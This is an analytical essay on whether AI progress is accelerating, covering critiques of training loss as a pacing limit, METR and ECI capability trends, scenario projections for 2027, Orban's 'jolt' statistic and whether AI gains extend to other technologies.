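Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve together with a critique of the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress.

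Kaplan also objects that OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a limit on AI development would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the measure. These objections cast little doubt on the past figures, since nobody was enforcing a limit then.

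Kaplan's first objection does affect the case for acceleration. If capability can jump while loss stays flat, a sudden fall in loss need not mean a sudden rise in capability. Techkoll reports that so far neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that using it well improves test results without changing the loss.

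### A lasting rise, a one-off shift or an S-curve

AI may now be speeding up AI research. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that faster progress now does not settle whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

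A new method can cause a one-off shift, raising the rate of progress only for a while. nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 each doubled their pace once, when they began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that such a catch-up would ultimately bring the old trend forward by less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly explains the drop in OpenAI's loss by saying that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed improvements then arrived together.

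Higher spending could also cause a temporary rise, because no company can keep multiplying its budget. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports an Anthropic co-founder's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is fewer than people tend to assume. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running models to complete METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If so, companies are buying the gains at a rate they cannot sustain.

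Progress may be following an S-curve and be about to slow down. This hypothesis can be tested only if its supporters name a ceiling, because an S-curve with a distant ceiling would look like an exponential throughout 2027.

The table extends the current figures under each reading. A week is 40 working hours.

| Reading | ECI record in November 2027 | Time horizon in November 2027 | Yearly fall in OpenAI's loss |
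|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates keep rising | Above 194 | Over 10 weeks | Over 0.16 |
| Rates stay at their new level | 188 to 194 | About 10 weeks | About 0.16 |
| One-off shift, then the old pace | About 181 | About 3 weeks | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| S-curve now at its midpoint | Ever smaller gains | Under 2 weeks | Ever smaller |

The ECI range reflects the difference between the trend of 14 points a year and the 20 points gained in the latest year. For the loss under a one-off shift, the upper figure is the average yearly fall since GPT-3.5. If delayed work explains the recent drop, that average is a better guide than the flat years. The three measures could also give conflicting results, so anyone who wants to use them as a test should say now which one counts.

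### Orban's jolting technologies

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, tried to turn acceleration in AI into a hypothesis that data could support or refute. If C is a measure of capability, its first derivative is the speed of progress and its second derivative the acceleration. The third derivative, which Orban calls the jolt, shows whether the acceleration is itself increasing. Orban divides it by C to make different technologies comparable:

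J = C‴/C.

The hypothesis is that J stays above zero for AI.

But a plain exponential passes this test. If C = e^(kt) with k > 0, its third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive. Even C = t³ has a positive third derivative, although its percentage growth rate falls steadily. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, which a claim of rising growth rates requires.

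Another of Orban's formulas would work better:

J_N = (C‴·C) / (C′·C″).

This statistic equals 1 for an exponential and 3 for a hyperbola. It is greater than 1 for a double exponential and slightly less than 1 for the early part of an S-curve. A value that stayed above 1 on a measure chosen in advance would be evidence against steady exponential growth.

Third derivatives are very hard to estimate. Estimating one from four equally spaced readings means calculating y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁. If each reading has an independent error of typical size σ, the result has an error of about 4.5σ. Orban therefore smooths the data and combines several signs of a jolt. In simulations with little noise, this detector found 95 percent of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5 percent of the series without one. With a lot of noise, it found 85 percent of the jolts and raised false alarms in 15 percent of the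 series without one. If one series in ten really contained a jolt, more than 60 percent of the alarms in noisy data would be false.

Orban has not yet applied the method to real data and says that suitable long records are lacking. Here too, the result depends on the choice of scale. METR's horizon has a positive jolt when measured in hours, but its logarithm has none if the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

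### From AI to all technology

The law of accelerating returns is meant to apply to every technology, so faster progress in AI supports it only if the cause of that progress also operates in other fields. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks does not directly improve batteries or engines. AI is also a poor sample of technology in general, because people study it closely for its fast improvement. The price-performance of computing, the law's original example, has grown more slowly since about 2000, and anyone who counts AI progress as confirming the law must also count this slowdown against it.

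AI progress is uneven across tasks. The acceleration Epoch AI found was in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. METR's latest tests included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

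The acceleration in AI could still spread to other fields if AI does their research. Magee and Benson's improvement rates for 28 kinds of technology would make a good baseline for testing this. If AI causes a general acceleration, repeating their measurements in the 2030s should show higher rates in most of the 28, including slowly improving ones such as electric motors and batteries.
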